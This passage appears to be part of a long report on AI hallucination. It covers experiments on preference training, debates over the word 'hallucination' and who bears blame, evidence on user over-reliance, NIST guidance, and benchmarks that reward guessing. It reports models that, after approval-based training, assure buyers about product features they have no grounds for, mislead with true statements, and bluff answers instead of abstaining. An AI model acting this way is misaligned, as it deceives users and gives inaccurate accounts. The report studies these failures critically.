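| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. In one example, a buyer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the model's answer was that the information didn't include the panel type for two of the sets, and that the third was not OLED. After training, its answer was that the two sets with no panel type listed could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

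The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.36. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true. If so, the internal signal partly supports the word "bullshit", because a system that has the relevant information but generates a pleasing answer regardless is more like Frankfurt's bullshitter than a system that lacks the information.

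But the results also count against the claim that language models are indifferent to truth by nature. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature in 87.5% of cases where it was present and 11.8% of cases where it was absent, which is some way from indifference. How indifferent the model was depended on what the developers rewarded, and they can reward something else. The buyer could not see the features, so could not mark down a false reassurance.

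Applying these percentages to current chatbots would be a mistake, because the models were small and are now old, and the researchers trained them for a single narrow goal. The "internal belief" is the model's response to a differently worded question, which is only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. The shop tests whether a model reports information in its prompt, whereas *Marlow* arose because the model had no such information.

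Liang and colleagues also looked for four forms of bullshit that people use: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. After training, all four became more common in the shop, and paltering became more harmful. Its estimated effect on how well the buyers' choices served them, taken from a regression, went from −0.49 to −0.89, which made it worse than unverified claims.

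These categories are harder to apply than a list of objects in a photograph. The researchers used a language model as the judge and checked it against human raters, who agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of them agreed. "Weasel words" are especially hard to judge, because a phrase such as "may help in some cases" can be an evasion or an honest statement of doubt.

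Another part of the study bears more directly on blame. In one scenario, a chatbot is instructed to sell a used car that has had minor accidents and has a misfiring engine. GPT-4o-mini disclosed both problems but suggested that the engine "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars". When the researchers told models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims increased by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A buyer who later paid for a new engine might reasonably complain about both the model and whoever wrote its instructions.

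### Who escapes blame

In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater give three reasons why the word "hallucination" matters. First, a misleading term gives the public a wrong idea of how the technology works. Second, a term from human psychology encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that lack them. They cite the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users did this, and a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Third, if people treat the program as an agent, they may blame it instead of the people who use or program it.

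"Bullshit" is an odd remedy for anthropomorphism because, like "hallucination", it describes something people do. The hard version even attributes an intention to deceive to ChatGPT, and a company might be content for people to be angry at a deceitful program. Bergstrom and Ogbunu's version avoids this by attributing the intention to the developers.

Calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit" can also direct blame at the wrong user. In "ChatGPT is bullshit", three philosophers treat the person using ChatGPT as the bullshitter, but they are thinking of students who submit generated essays. The charge may be fair to those students, but Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, wanted real cases.

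The engineer Tshilidzi Marwala objects to "hallucination" for different reasons. In *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, published by United Nations University in August 2025, he complains that the metaphor obscures a "technical flaw". He says it makes a prediction error sound like an uncontrollable glitch in an emerging mind, which distracts people from causes such as incomplete training data and missing fact checks. He wants better data, algorithms and engineering. His claim that models have no inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know" is at best misleading about current products, since GPT-5 mini, for example, often declined to answer.

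So the same complaint supports both sides of the wider dispute. Marwala thinks the word hides a fault that engineers could repair, while the Glasgow philosophers think it hides the people who should answer for the result. The difference is one of emphasis, though, because Marwala also warns that "hallucination" helps developers and companies avoid blame by presenting a predictable failure as a charming human quirk. One of his proposed replacements, "model confabulation", also borrows a term from psychiatry.

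In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (September 2026), Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone extend the criticism to most of the vocabulary of AI governance. They argue that words such as "learning", "memory", "values" and "trust" bring assumptions from psychology into rules about software. Their table of such words includes "hallucination", which they say presupposes a continuing subject with expectations about reality and presents a basic property of probabilistic text generation as a temporary "perceptual glitch". They take no position on machine consciousness, but they claim that a model's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the mental states that similar behaviour would indicate in a person.

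Lasser-Chere and colleagues use Microsoft's Bing Chat as their main example. In February 2023 it professed love for a journalist. Microsoft described the model as becoming confused in long conversations and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that psychological language made this limit easier to think of than technical responses, such as software that detects when a model's output drifts from its usual pattern. But they concede that they cannot show that different language would have changed Microsoft's decisions, and that the limit was defensible on purely technical grounds. They call their work a conceptual analysis, not an empirical study. Two of the three also work for Redpanda, a company that has developed control systems for AI agents, and the paper recommends external controls of that general kind.

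Some of their examples are weak. They criticise Article 15 of the EU's AI Act for requiring systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, because they associate those words with character and biography, but engineers also use them about pumps and aircraft engines. The paper is more persuasive about a model's reports on itself. When a model reviews its own answer, the same statistical process generates both, so the review is not independent evidence. Schwartz relied on such a review when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

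### How much depends on the word

Use of the word "hallucination" has not stopped courts from holding people responsible. Lawyers and commentators routinely call invented citations hallucinations, but judges have still fined and suspended the lawyers who filed them. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada made an argument close to the excuse that the critics fear, and the tribunal rejected it.

People have also long used psychological words without being misled by them. Lawyers say that a company "knew" about a defect, although a company has no mind. Lasser-Chere and colleagues themselves point out that courts dealt with corporate intent by developing rules of liability rather than by finding a mind inside the company, and they take this as a model for governing AI. The precedent also suggests that a borrowed word does little harm where the rules about responsibility are clear.

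Anthropomorphism does not explain the best-known mistake either. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, so he expected it to be as reliable as a database. Telling him that the program was not a person would hardly have helped, but warning him that it invents court cases might have.

The critics could still be right about the public, who are not bound by rules of evidence and may never read a judgment. An experiment could settle whether "hallucination" changes how much people trust a chatbot or whom they blame for its errors. Researchers could give several groups the same account of the *Marlow* brief, varying only whether the chatbot "hallucinated", "confabulated", "bullshitted" or "generated" a false citation, and ask each group to divide the blame between the lawyer and the vendor. The Scientific American article, Marwala's article and Lasser-Chere and colleagues' paper report no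 such test. The claim that the word shifts blame is plausible, but these works support it only with analogies and examples.

Renaming hallucination would not correct the lawyer's false citation. The wording of warnings probably matters more. A lawyer who reads that a chatbot "may invent court cases, including the names of real judges" knows what to check, which is not clear from a notice that it "may hallucinate".

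## Harms that accuracy does not measure, from 2024

Suppose the lawyer's chatbot stops inventing cases. She asks it about spoiled freight, and it cites *Ashby*, summarises the ruling correctly and adds three other real judgments, all of which favour her client. It omits two that favour the other side, because training on users' approval has made agreeable answers more likely. Checking each statement would reveal no errors, but she would still arrive in court unprepared for the two opposing judgments.

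In *Beyond Accuracy*, the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object that data protection authorities and AI companies both treat accuracy as the main measure of whether developers have dealt with hallucination. They argue that pursuing accuracy alone can obscure other harms or make them worse, which they call the accuracy paradox. They still want developers to improve accuracy, which they describe as necessary but insufficient.

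The one-sided list of cases is enough to show that accuracy scores miss some harms. The stronger claim, that a rise in accuracy can itself cause harm, depends on how people behave when a tool gets better, so it needs evidence.

### Trust, autonomy and social progress

Li and colleagues contrast accuracy with three things regulators say they want. The first is trustworthiness. An answer is accurate if it matches an answer key, but a reader relying on it also needs to know what supports it and how sure she should be. They worry that people see a good overall score, assume the answer in front of them is right, and stop checking. They also complain that the workings of more capable models are harder to inspect. For instance, OpenAI hid the step-by-step reasoning of its o1 model, and some users reported receiving warnings after asking to see it.

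But the concealment was a company's decision, and a developer could publish the reasoning of an equally accurate model. A more serious weakness is their claim that gains in accuracy only make text sound more plausible. That may be true of accuracy at predicting the next token, but it isn't true of accuracy on the factual tests described earlier, where some models gave several times as many correct answers as others.

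The contrast with individual autonomy concerns steering people without telling them anything false. One user reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi and supplied a working link. An OpenAI engineer responded to a similar complaint by saying that the company did not run advertisements and that the recommendation was a hallucination. As Li and colleagues point out, the product, price and link in such a recommendation can all be genuine, so an accuracy test would not detect a problem. The simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* supports this argument better than the anecdote does, because after preference training, misleading buyers with true statements did more damage there than making unverified claims.

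They also cite a debating experiment in which GPT-4 could tailor its arguments to the person it was addressing. They report that it outperformed human persuaders in 64.4% of cases and made people 81.2% more likely to move towards its side. These figures look like one result stated twice, since 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81. The experiment shows that a model can be very persuasive, but not that more accurate models persuade better, which the strong form of the paradox would require.

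Li and colleagues group several long-term effects on society under "social progress". If millions of people consult a few models with similar leanings, their opinions may converge, and minority views may become harder to find. People who get Wikipedia's contents through a chatbot have less reason to contribute to Wikipedia. Users may also lose skills. In one study of 54 people, those who wrote essays with a language model showed lower brain connectivity and felt less ownership of the work. In another study, of 293 writers, stories written with AI help were more fluent but more alike.

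Both studies compare people who had an AI tool with people who did not, so neither can show what happens when the tool becomes more accurate. The 293 writers wrote fiction, where accuracy barely matters.

Li and colleagues give a better example, discrimination. Equality sometimes requires people to ignore accurate information. A chatbot might correctly infer from a tenant's spelling that she left school early, and so give her a less complete account of her rights than it would give a solicitor. The correct inference causes the harm, but it is an inference about the user, and a regulator could forbid such inferences while still requiring accuracy about housing law.

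### When a better tool passes on more errors

The over-trust argument is the part of the paradox that really is paradoxical, and simple arithmetic shows when it works. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of answers that the user checks, and d the share of wrong answers that a check catches. If she checks without knowing which answers are wrong, then

errors passed on per answer = e × (1 − c × d)

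The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Tool A is wrong once in 100 answers, so its users check only one answer in ten. Tool B is wrong five times in 100, and its users check every answer. Users catch 90% of the errors in the answers they check.

| Per 10,000 answers | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 500 |
| Answers checked | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers caught | 9 | 450 |
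| Wrong answers passed on | 91 | 50 |

Tool A is more accurate but puts more falsehoods into circulation. A regulator who looked only at the error rate would choose it, and courts would receive almost twice as many invented cases as with the other tool.

However, the result depends on tool B's users being very diligent. If nobody checked tool A's answers, 100 errors would get through. Tool B does better than that only if its users check at least 89% of its answers, and lawyers such as Schwartz and Feldman checked far fewer. For people who check half or less of what they read, whichever tool they use, the more accurate tool is safer.

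Checking also takes time. At three minutes a check, the users of tool B spend 500 hours and the users of tool A spend 50, so avoiding each of the 41 errors takes about 11 extra hours of work. That may be worthwhile to keep *Marlow* out of a brief, but hardly anyone would spend that long to avoid a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

The errors that remain in a better tool may be harder to see, which would support Li and colleagues. For example, a model described a genuine warehouse case as a case about a carrier. If a check caught only half of tool A's errors, checking every answer would still let 50 through, the same number as tool B. Habits formed on easy questions may make this worse. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) reports some evidence that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented when people asked about scientific topics on which experts broadly agree. Someone who has found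 a chatbot reliable on such topics could reasonably but wrongly expect it to be as reliable on a disputed one.

### What experiments on reliance have found

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier experiments on reliance. Telling people how accurate a system was or giving them explanations could increase their reliance on it, while conveying uncertainty could reduce it. The finding about accuracy supports the premise of the paradox, that accuracy lowers vigilance. But relying more on a more accurate system is partly sensible. For the paradox to hold, people's checking has to fall faster than errors do, and greater reliance does not establish that.

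According to the same summary, people who look things up with a model notice whether its answers are consistent more than whether they are correct. Semantic entropy, the automatic check on whether a model's answers agree, has the same weakness, so neither the software nor the lawyer would catch a false citation that the model gives every time.

Confident wording is a separate problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes an experiment with 45 bilingual participants for each language studied. The researchers told participants they would be working with an AI agent on trivia questions. They chose 60 hard questions so that people would rely on the model instead of their own knowledge, and each participant saw 30 with responses in English and 30 with responses in the other language. To estimate the risk, the researchers multiplied the rate at which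 people relied on answers worded with certainty by the rate at which models were overconfident. They judged the risk high in every language, and the figure for Japanese was nearly 1.6 times the figure for English.

That product is an estimate, not a count of actual mistakes. The reliance rate comes from trivia questions and the overconfidence rate from exam questions. People who cannot judge an answer must rely mostly on its wording. Still, a safeguard that works for English speakers may not work for everyone, and a developer who tests only in English would not notice if it failed for others.

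*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that found no statistically significant differences in people's confidence in a model's response between a baseline and three ways of displaying the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty was attached to single tokens, to relations within the answer, or to the output as a whole. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average confidence was 3.58 for the baseline, 3.62 for tokens, 3.44 for relations and 3.50 for the whole output.

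Participants who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the model more often, and they were more confident in their own final answers than those who saw it marked on relations, by about a third of a standard deviation. A designer who added token markings to make users more careful could therefore make them less careful, although more agreement is only bad if the model is wrong.

In every condition, participants were also more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong. This is evidence against the idea that users believe any fluent sentence. People seem to have some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and it would be useful to know which displays improve it. A warning that lowers trust in all answers equally would make the lawyer more doubtful of both *Ashby* and *Marlow* without helping her tell them apart.

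However, training on human preferences can make a model sound surer than it should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct, and that readers take a plain statement with no expression of doubt as a confident one. The paper recommends expressions of doubt or confidence scores, but says only that they "could help". That caution seems right given the experiment with the three displays.

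### Errors that nobody intended

Misinformation research has studied for years how people come to believe false things, but Shao argues that it needs adapting before it can offer remedies for AI hallucination. Much of that research explains falsehoods by the motives or biases of whoever spreads them, and a language model has no beliefs or aims.

Shao's framework borrows the idea of supply and demand. Supply covers how false output arises: topics on which nobody has reliable knowledge, reliable knowledge that the model cannot reach, opaque training, and weak checks on the output. Shao pictures some of these as slices of Swiss cheese, where a falsehood gets through if the holes line up. Demand covers how people receive the output. A confident tone makes individuals more likely to believe it, and groups pass the falsehood on. At the institutional level, there is no author whose honesty or agenda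 anyone could challenge.

Dividing the problem into supply and demand is useful because a single error rate does not distinguish the two. In *Marlow*, a database check would reduce supply, while a lawyer who reads her cases reduces demand. The earlier formula has the same structure, with e on the supply side and c and d on the demand side.

The line between hallucination and human misinformation is less clear than the framework suggests. Shao defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, which includes honest mistakes, so intent cannot separate the two. The opening example also blurs the line, because people wrote the April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers that Google's AI Overview presented as fact. Some familiar remedies also work for both human and AI errors. A fact-checker can look for *Marlow* in the law reports without knowing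 whether a person or a program made it up.

Shao acknowledges that the idea that hallucinations are especially persuasive is speculative, and that the effect of small disclaimers on public trust is unknown. Studies have found that telling readers about the use of AI has mixed effects on how accurate they think the content is. Many people may not know that they need to be on guard. In one survey Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% realised it.

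The education researchers Tlili and Burgos (2025), in *AI Hallucinations?*, write that efforts to eliminate AI hallucination "should focus first on humans". They argue that people lie, stereotype and follow the crowd, and these failings pass into the systems they build. Designers also tend to assume that users think as they do, and then blame the users when something goes wrong.

That last point is a fair warning to anyone who blames the *Marlow* affair entirely on the lawyer. As a general programme, though, "humans first" starts with the hardest task. Nobody knows how to rid a profession of bias, whereas a vendor can add a database check. Human prejudice also doesn't explain an invented birthday. Calling human failings "human hallucination" makes the case look stronger than it is, because it suggests a common cause for errors that may share only a name.

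Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, describe three traps for users: mistaking a description for the thing described, mistaking a quick impression for a reasoned judgment, and treating agreement as proof. Schwartz fell into all three when he took a citation for a case, thought it looked right, and asked the chatbot that had generated it whether it was real. Rosenbacke and colleagues want products to interrupt this sequence with prompts to reflect and with deliberate disagreement. A legal chatbot might, for example, follow every answer with the strongest argument against it. The paper offers a conceptual argument and some worked examples, so whether users would read the disagreement is still unknown.

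### What voluntary guidelines ask for

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary generative AI profile to accompany its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile lists twelve risks. One is "confabulation", NIST's term for the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. Others include harmful bias and homogenization, damage to the integrity of information, and poor arrangements between people and machines. This last risk includes over-reliance and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

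The profile suggests more than 200 actions, many of them quite general. It recommends that organisations verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before and after release. The company that sold the lawyer her chatbot could do this by linking every case name to the judgment in a recognised database. The link for *Marlow* would lead nowhere, and she would discover the problem in seconds. Links mainly help by making checking easier, so people are more likely to do it, but they cannot guarantee that a summary is right.

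Disclosing uncertainty is hard to do well. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which to check. Li and colleagues say that such notices do more to limit liability than to help users. Selective warnings carry a different risk. *AI Hallucinations?* cites a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, which found that attaching warnings to some false news headlines made people think the headlines without warnings were more accurate. If warnings in chatbots have the same effect, labeling doubtful citations would make a false one that the software had missed seem more credible.

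Human review needs a named person with enough time and the authority to stop the document from going out. Feldman's first brief cited 60 cases. At three minutes each, a colleague could have looked them all up in three hours and would have found the 14 that did not exist. Feldman instead described several rounds of review by software. Review can fail even when qualified people do it. In *Dec*, the government's lawyers missed two false citations in their opponent's brief. A rule that "a human must review the output" is therefore of little use unless it specifies what the reviewer must look up.

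Courts seldom establish which product generated a false citation, and incident reporting would help supply that information. If vendors kept a public record of confirmed failures, with the product, the version and the type of question, a law firm could compare products, and a vendor could warn other customers who had received the same false case. But a company that reports honestly looks worse than a rival that doesn't. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes, but that protection is harder to arrange under a voluntary scheme.

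The evidence for these measures is uneven. There is good reason to think that checking against a database catches invented cases, because MacMull and others have caught them that way. Evidence on displayed uncertainty is mixed, and the experiments measured what people believed and whether they agreed with the model, not whether a false statement did any damage. A large law firm could find out more by introducing linked citations in half its offices and counting the false citations that reached a final draft in each half.

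### Affected groups as evaluators

The NIST profile also recommends gathering feedback from users, civil society groups and affected communities through methods such as focus groups, surveys and small user studies. Li and colleagues have a similar aim, which they call pluralism. They propose auditing whether a model presents more than one side of a contested subject and shows where its material came from.

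The argument for involving the people affected is strongest on questions that an answer key leaves out. The memory test by Cheng and colleagues, for instance, excluded questions on which sources disagreed. Those who write the tests also decide which errors count as serious. A developer's staff might treat a wrong date in an answer about eviction as one error among many, while a tenants' group would know that it can lead to someone losing her home.

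Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an answer meets cultural criteria. A phrase that signals doubt in English may signal only politeness when translated, and a model may present one community's mourning customs as the norm without saying anything false. People from the community concerned can notice such problems better than a program that compares the answer with an encyclopedia. The high overreliance risk for Japanese is modest evidence for using cultural criteria, since it shows that results from English speakers don't automatically carry over to other languages.

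Participation works less well for settling facts. *Marlow* does not exist, whatever a panel of tenants or lawyers decides, and a community can be wrong about its own history. Organisers also have to choose who speaks for a group, and the people with time to attend may be its least typical members. It therefore makes sense for affected people to decide what to test and how much each kind of error matters, and for whoever can check the record to establish the facts. Even then, involving affected people means little if the developer is free to ignore the results.

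### How far the concept can stretch

A critic could say that *Beyond Accuracy* wins its argument by definition. Its table of hallucinations includes flattery, a deferential tone, oversimplification, a narrowed perspective and even lower-quality answers to badly written questions. If all of these are hallucinations, then hallucination obviously goes beyond factual error. Tlili and Burgos go further, citing an incident in which Google's Gemini told a student to die. The output was appalling, but it wasn't a false statement that anyone might have believed.

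Nobody can test a remedy for such a wide concept. If a developer halves the number of invented citations but flattery rises by a fifth, Li and colleagues provide no way to tell whether hallucination has gone up or down. Oversimplification is particularly hard to identify because every short answer leaves something out, and an explanation that is too simple for a judge may be right for a twelve-year-old. The human raters in *Machine Bullshit* could hardly agree even on what counted as evasive language.

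The best reply is to name the harms separately. The NIST profile already does this, and so does the governance survey by Jiang and colleagues. The survey puts bias in a different layer from hallucination, among harms that arise when models, data and people interact. Tembine also gives each kind of failure its own measure of risk, which covers both rare disasters and frequent small faults. The principle is sound, though thirty or so measures may be more than anyone will use.

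Several of these harms can be tested once they are separated. To measure flattery, a researcher can ask a model for the leading cases on spoiled freight twice, once as the carrier's lawyer and once as the customer's, and compare the lists. To measure narrowed perspective, she can have specialists list the main positions on a question in advance, then count how many the model mentions. Engineers can then try to improve these scores like any others.

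This reply leaves most of Li and colleagues' argument intact. Their warning to regulators that a single accuracy figure would hide other harms is just as true if those harms are not called hallucination. But they would have to give up the suggestion that all of these faults are one phenomenon that engineers have misunderstood. If flattery and one-sidedness are measurable properties of a model, engineers can work on some of the faults used to argue that the problem is social, though someone still has to decide how much flattery is too much.

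### Enforcement and official truth

Unenforced guidelines may change very little. A company can carry out only the easy actions in the NIST profile and still advertise that it has adopted it. Jiang and colleagues, who reviewed more than 300 works on AI governance, criticize fragmented rules and inconsistent enforcement, which they blame on a tendency to treat governance as an afterthought.

Voluntary texts can still have indirect legal force. A court deciding whether a vendor took reasonable care may ask what a recognised guideline recommended, and a vendor that ignored advice to verify citations would have to explain why. Legislatures can also attach consequences to voluntary documents. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds a violation through its own review can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed the NIST profile, although the law's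 prohibitions concern matters such as deliberate discrimination, not ordinary falsehoods.

An authority that punishes falsehood has to decide what is false, and stronger enforcement makes that power more dangerous. Official guidance can also change with the government. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. Supporters might call that a defence of free speech and opponents a political intrusion, but on either view whoever held office partly decided what counted as a harmful falsehood.

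Li and colleagues write that too much state interference with model output would look like censorship, while deregulation would leave private companies in control of the infrastructure of public debate. They see some promise in procedural rules such as transparency. But if those rules focus on accuracy, they expect developers to avoid trouble by making their models bland.

Procedural rules avoid the worst of this. A regulator can require a vendor to show its sources, publish its error rates and report failures without ruling on the causes of a war. A requirement to present several perspectives is harder to keep neutral, because somebody must decide which questions are open. Historians disagree about why the First World War began, so a model that gave only one account would mislead its users. But whether a court decided *Marlow v. Pemberton Freight* is not in dispute, and a model that offered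 two perspectives on it would be worse than one that gave the correct answer.

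## Tests that reward guessing, from 2025

Developers already work hard to raise their published accuracy on well-known benchmarks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that this effort helps explain why hallucination survives post-training, which is partly meant to remove it. Their bounds on pretraining errors apply only to the base model.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models to students, who may bluff when they don't know an answer because a blank earns nothing. Outside school, people who make up answers, such as someone's birthday, soon embarrass themselves and learn to admit when they don't know. But developers still judge language models mainly by exams.

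### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the model's best guess has a probability p of being right. Then

expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

score for abstaining = 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Some answer always has a chance above zero, because the number of plausible answers is finite and one of them must be right. A model that knows nothing about people's birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing would earn it nearly 3 points on average and produce about 997 false birthdays, while abstaining would earn it nothing.

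Kalai and his co-authors call the proof trivial. It also covers models with a search tool, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing. But it applies only to tests that reward guessing, so its importance largely depends on how common those tests are.

### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each rank models on a single test. In SWE-bench, models try to repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

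Nine of the ten benchmarks grade each answer, or each part of an answer, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice science exams and mathematics problems. In SWE-bench, a repair either passes the software's tests or fails, so a model gets the same score for reporting that it cannot fix a fault as for supplying a repair that doesn't work.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4, the score for a reply that does not help the user, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

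Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but the researchers do not accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence, not at random. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some reward "I don't know". One of these, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other prominent benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no reward for abstaining, so the pattern does not seem to be a result of how the ten were chosen.

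In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding one good hallucination test to the existing collection would be enough. They compare hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One test can stop a chatbot from doing that, because dropping the word hardly affects its other scores. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on almost every accuracy test, and a good score on a single hallucination test may not make up for those losses.

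### Error penalties and open rubrics

The traditional way to discourage guessing is to deduct points for wrong answers. India's JEE entrance exam has done this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold, t. Rearranging gives L = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint misprints the second penalty as 2.)

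Suppose the lawyer's chatbot is 60% sure that a case exists. The table shows whether it should cite the case.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 9 = −3.00 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the chatbot would earn 0.75 points by abstaining but could expect only 0.60 by answering.

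Penalties are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add an open rubric, in which each question states how errors and abstentions will be scored. If a test deducts points without saying so, the model can't know how cautious to be, and no single model is best at every penalty. A model that guesses freely would score best with a penalty of L = 0, while one that often abstains would score best at L = 9. When the question states the penalty, the same model can adjust how readily it guesses. Developers also don't have to agree on how bad an error is to compare models. According to the preprint, the thresholds could even be random, as long as each question states its own.

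On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Its GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5 mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5 mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

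The researchers want the owners of existing benchmarks to add open rubrics to them.

### The SimpleQA experiment

For their article in Nature, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a technique for reducing hallucinations look worth adopting. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The technique is a simple relative of semantic entropy. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer, and if not, it returns "I don't know".

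Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric unstated | L = 1, rubric unstated | L = 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

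When the rubric was not stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which for GPT-5 fell from about 44% to 14%. GPT-5 therefore gave roughly 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and 7 fewer right ones. A law firm would probably accept that exchange, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

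With a penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores when the rubric was stated and, as the middle column shows, when the penalty was unstated. The penalty, not its announcement, therefore makes the check worthwhile at L = 1. Announcing the penalty also improved the models' scores even without the check. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.05 to 0.18.

The announcement matters more at L = 0, where the model is told in the question to guess. The check no longer reduced accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73. But the researchers had changed the check for this case, so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This is reasonable when the rules are known, but it means the gain came from a different technique.

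At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though every question included the rule. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. To break even, a model has to be right on three quarters of the questions it attempts at a penalty of 3, and on nine tenths at a penalty of 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough to break even.

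The experiment used one set of short questions and the models' default settings, and the researchers say it is not a controlled comparison between companies. It shows only which scores go up. It did not test whether a better score would lead a developer to adopt the check.

### Whether models follow the stated rule

An open rubric is of little use if models don't follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with four families of small open models, each at three stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

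The models were responding to the phrase they were offered rather than to the penalty for errors. Without the extra line that offered it, they abstained slightly less as the penalty rose. Some declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence in the answer had changed. For one model, this happened on up to 40% of the questions.

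Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In another part of the study, Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. If an answer is 70% likely to be correct, a model should give it when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

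These models were much smaller than the four in the Nature experiment, which did adjust to the threshold to some extent. Mid-sized models seem to fall in between. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B gave its own confidence too little weight. A rise of one percentage point in its confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

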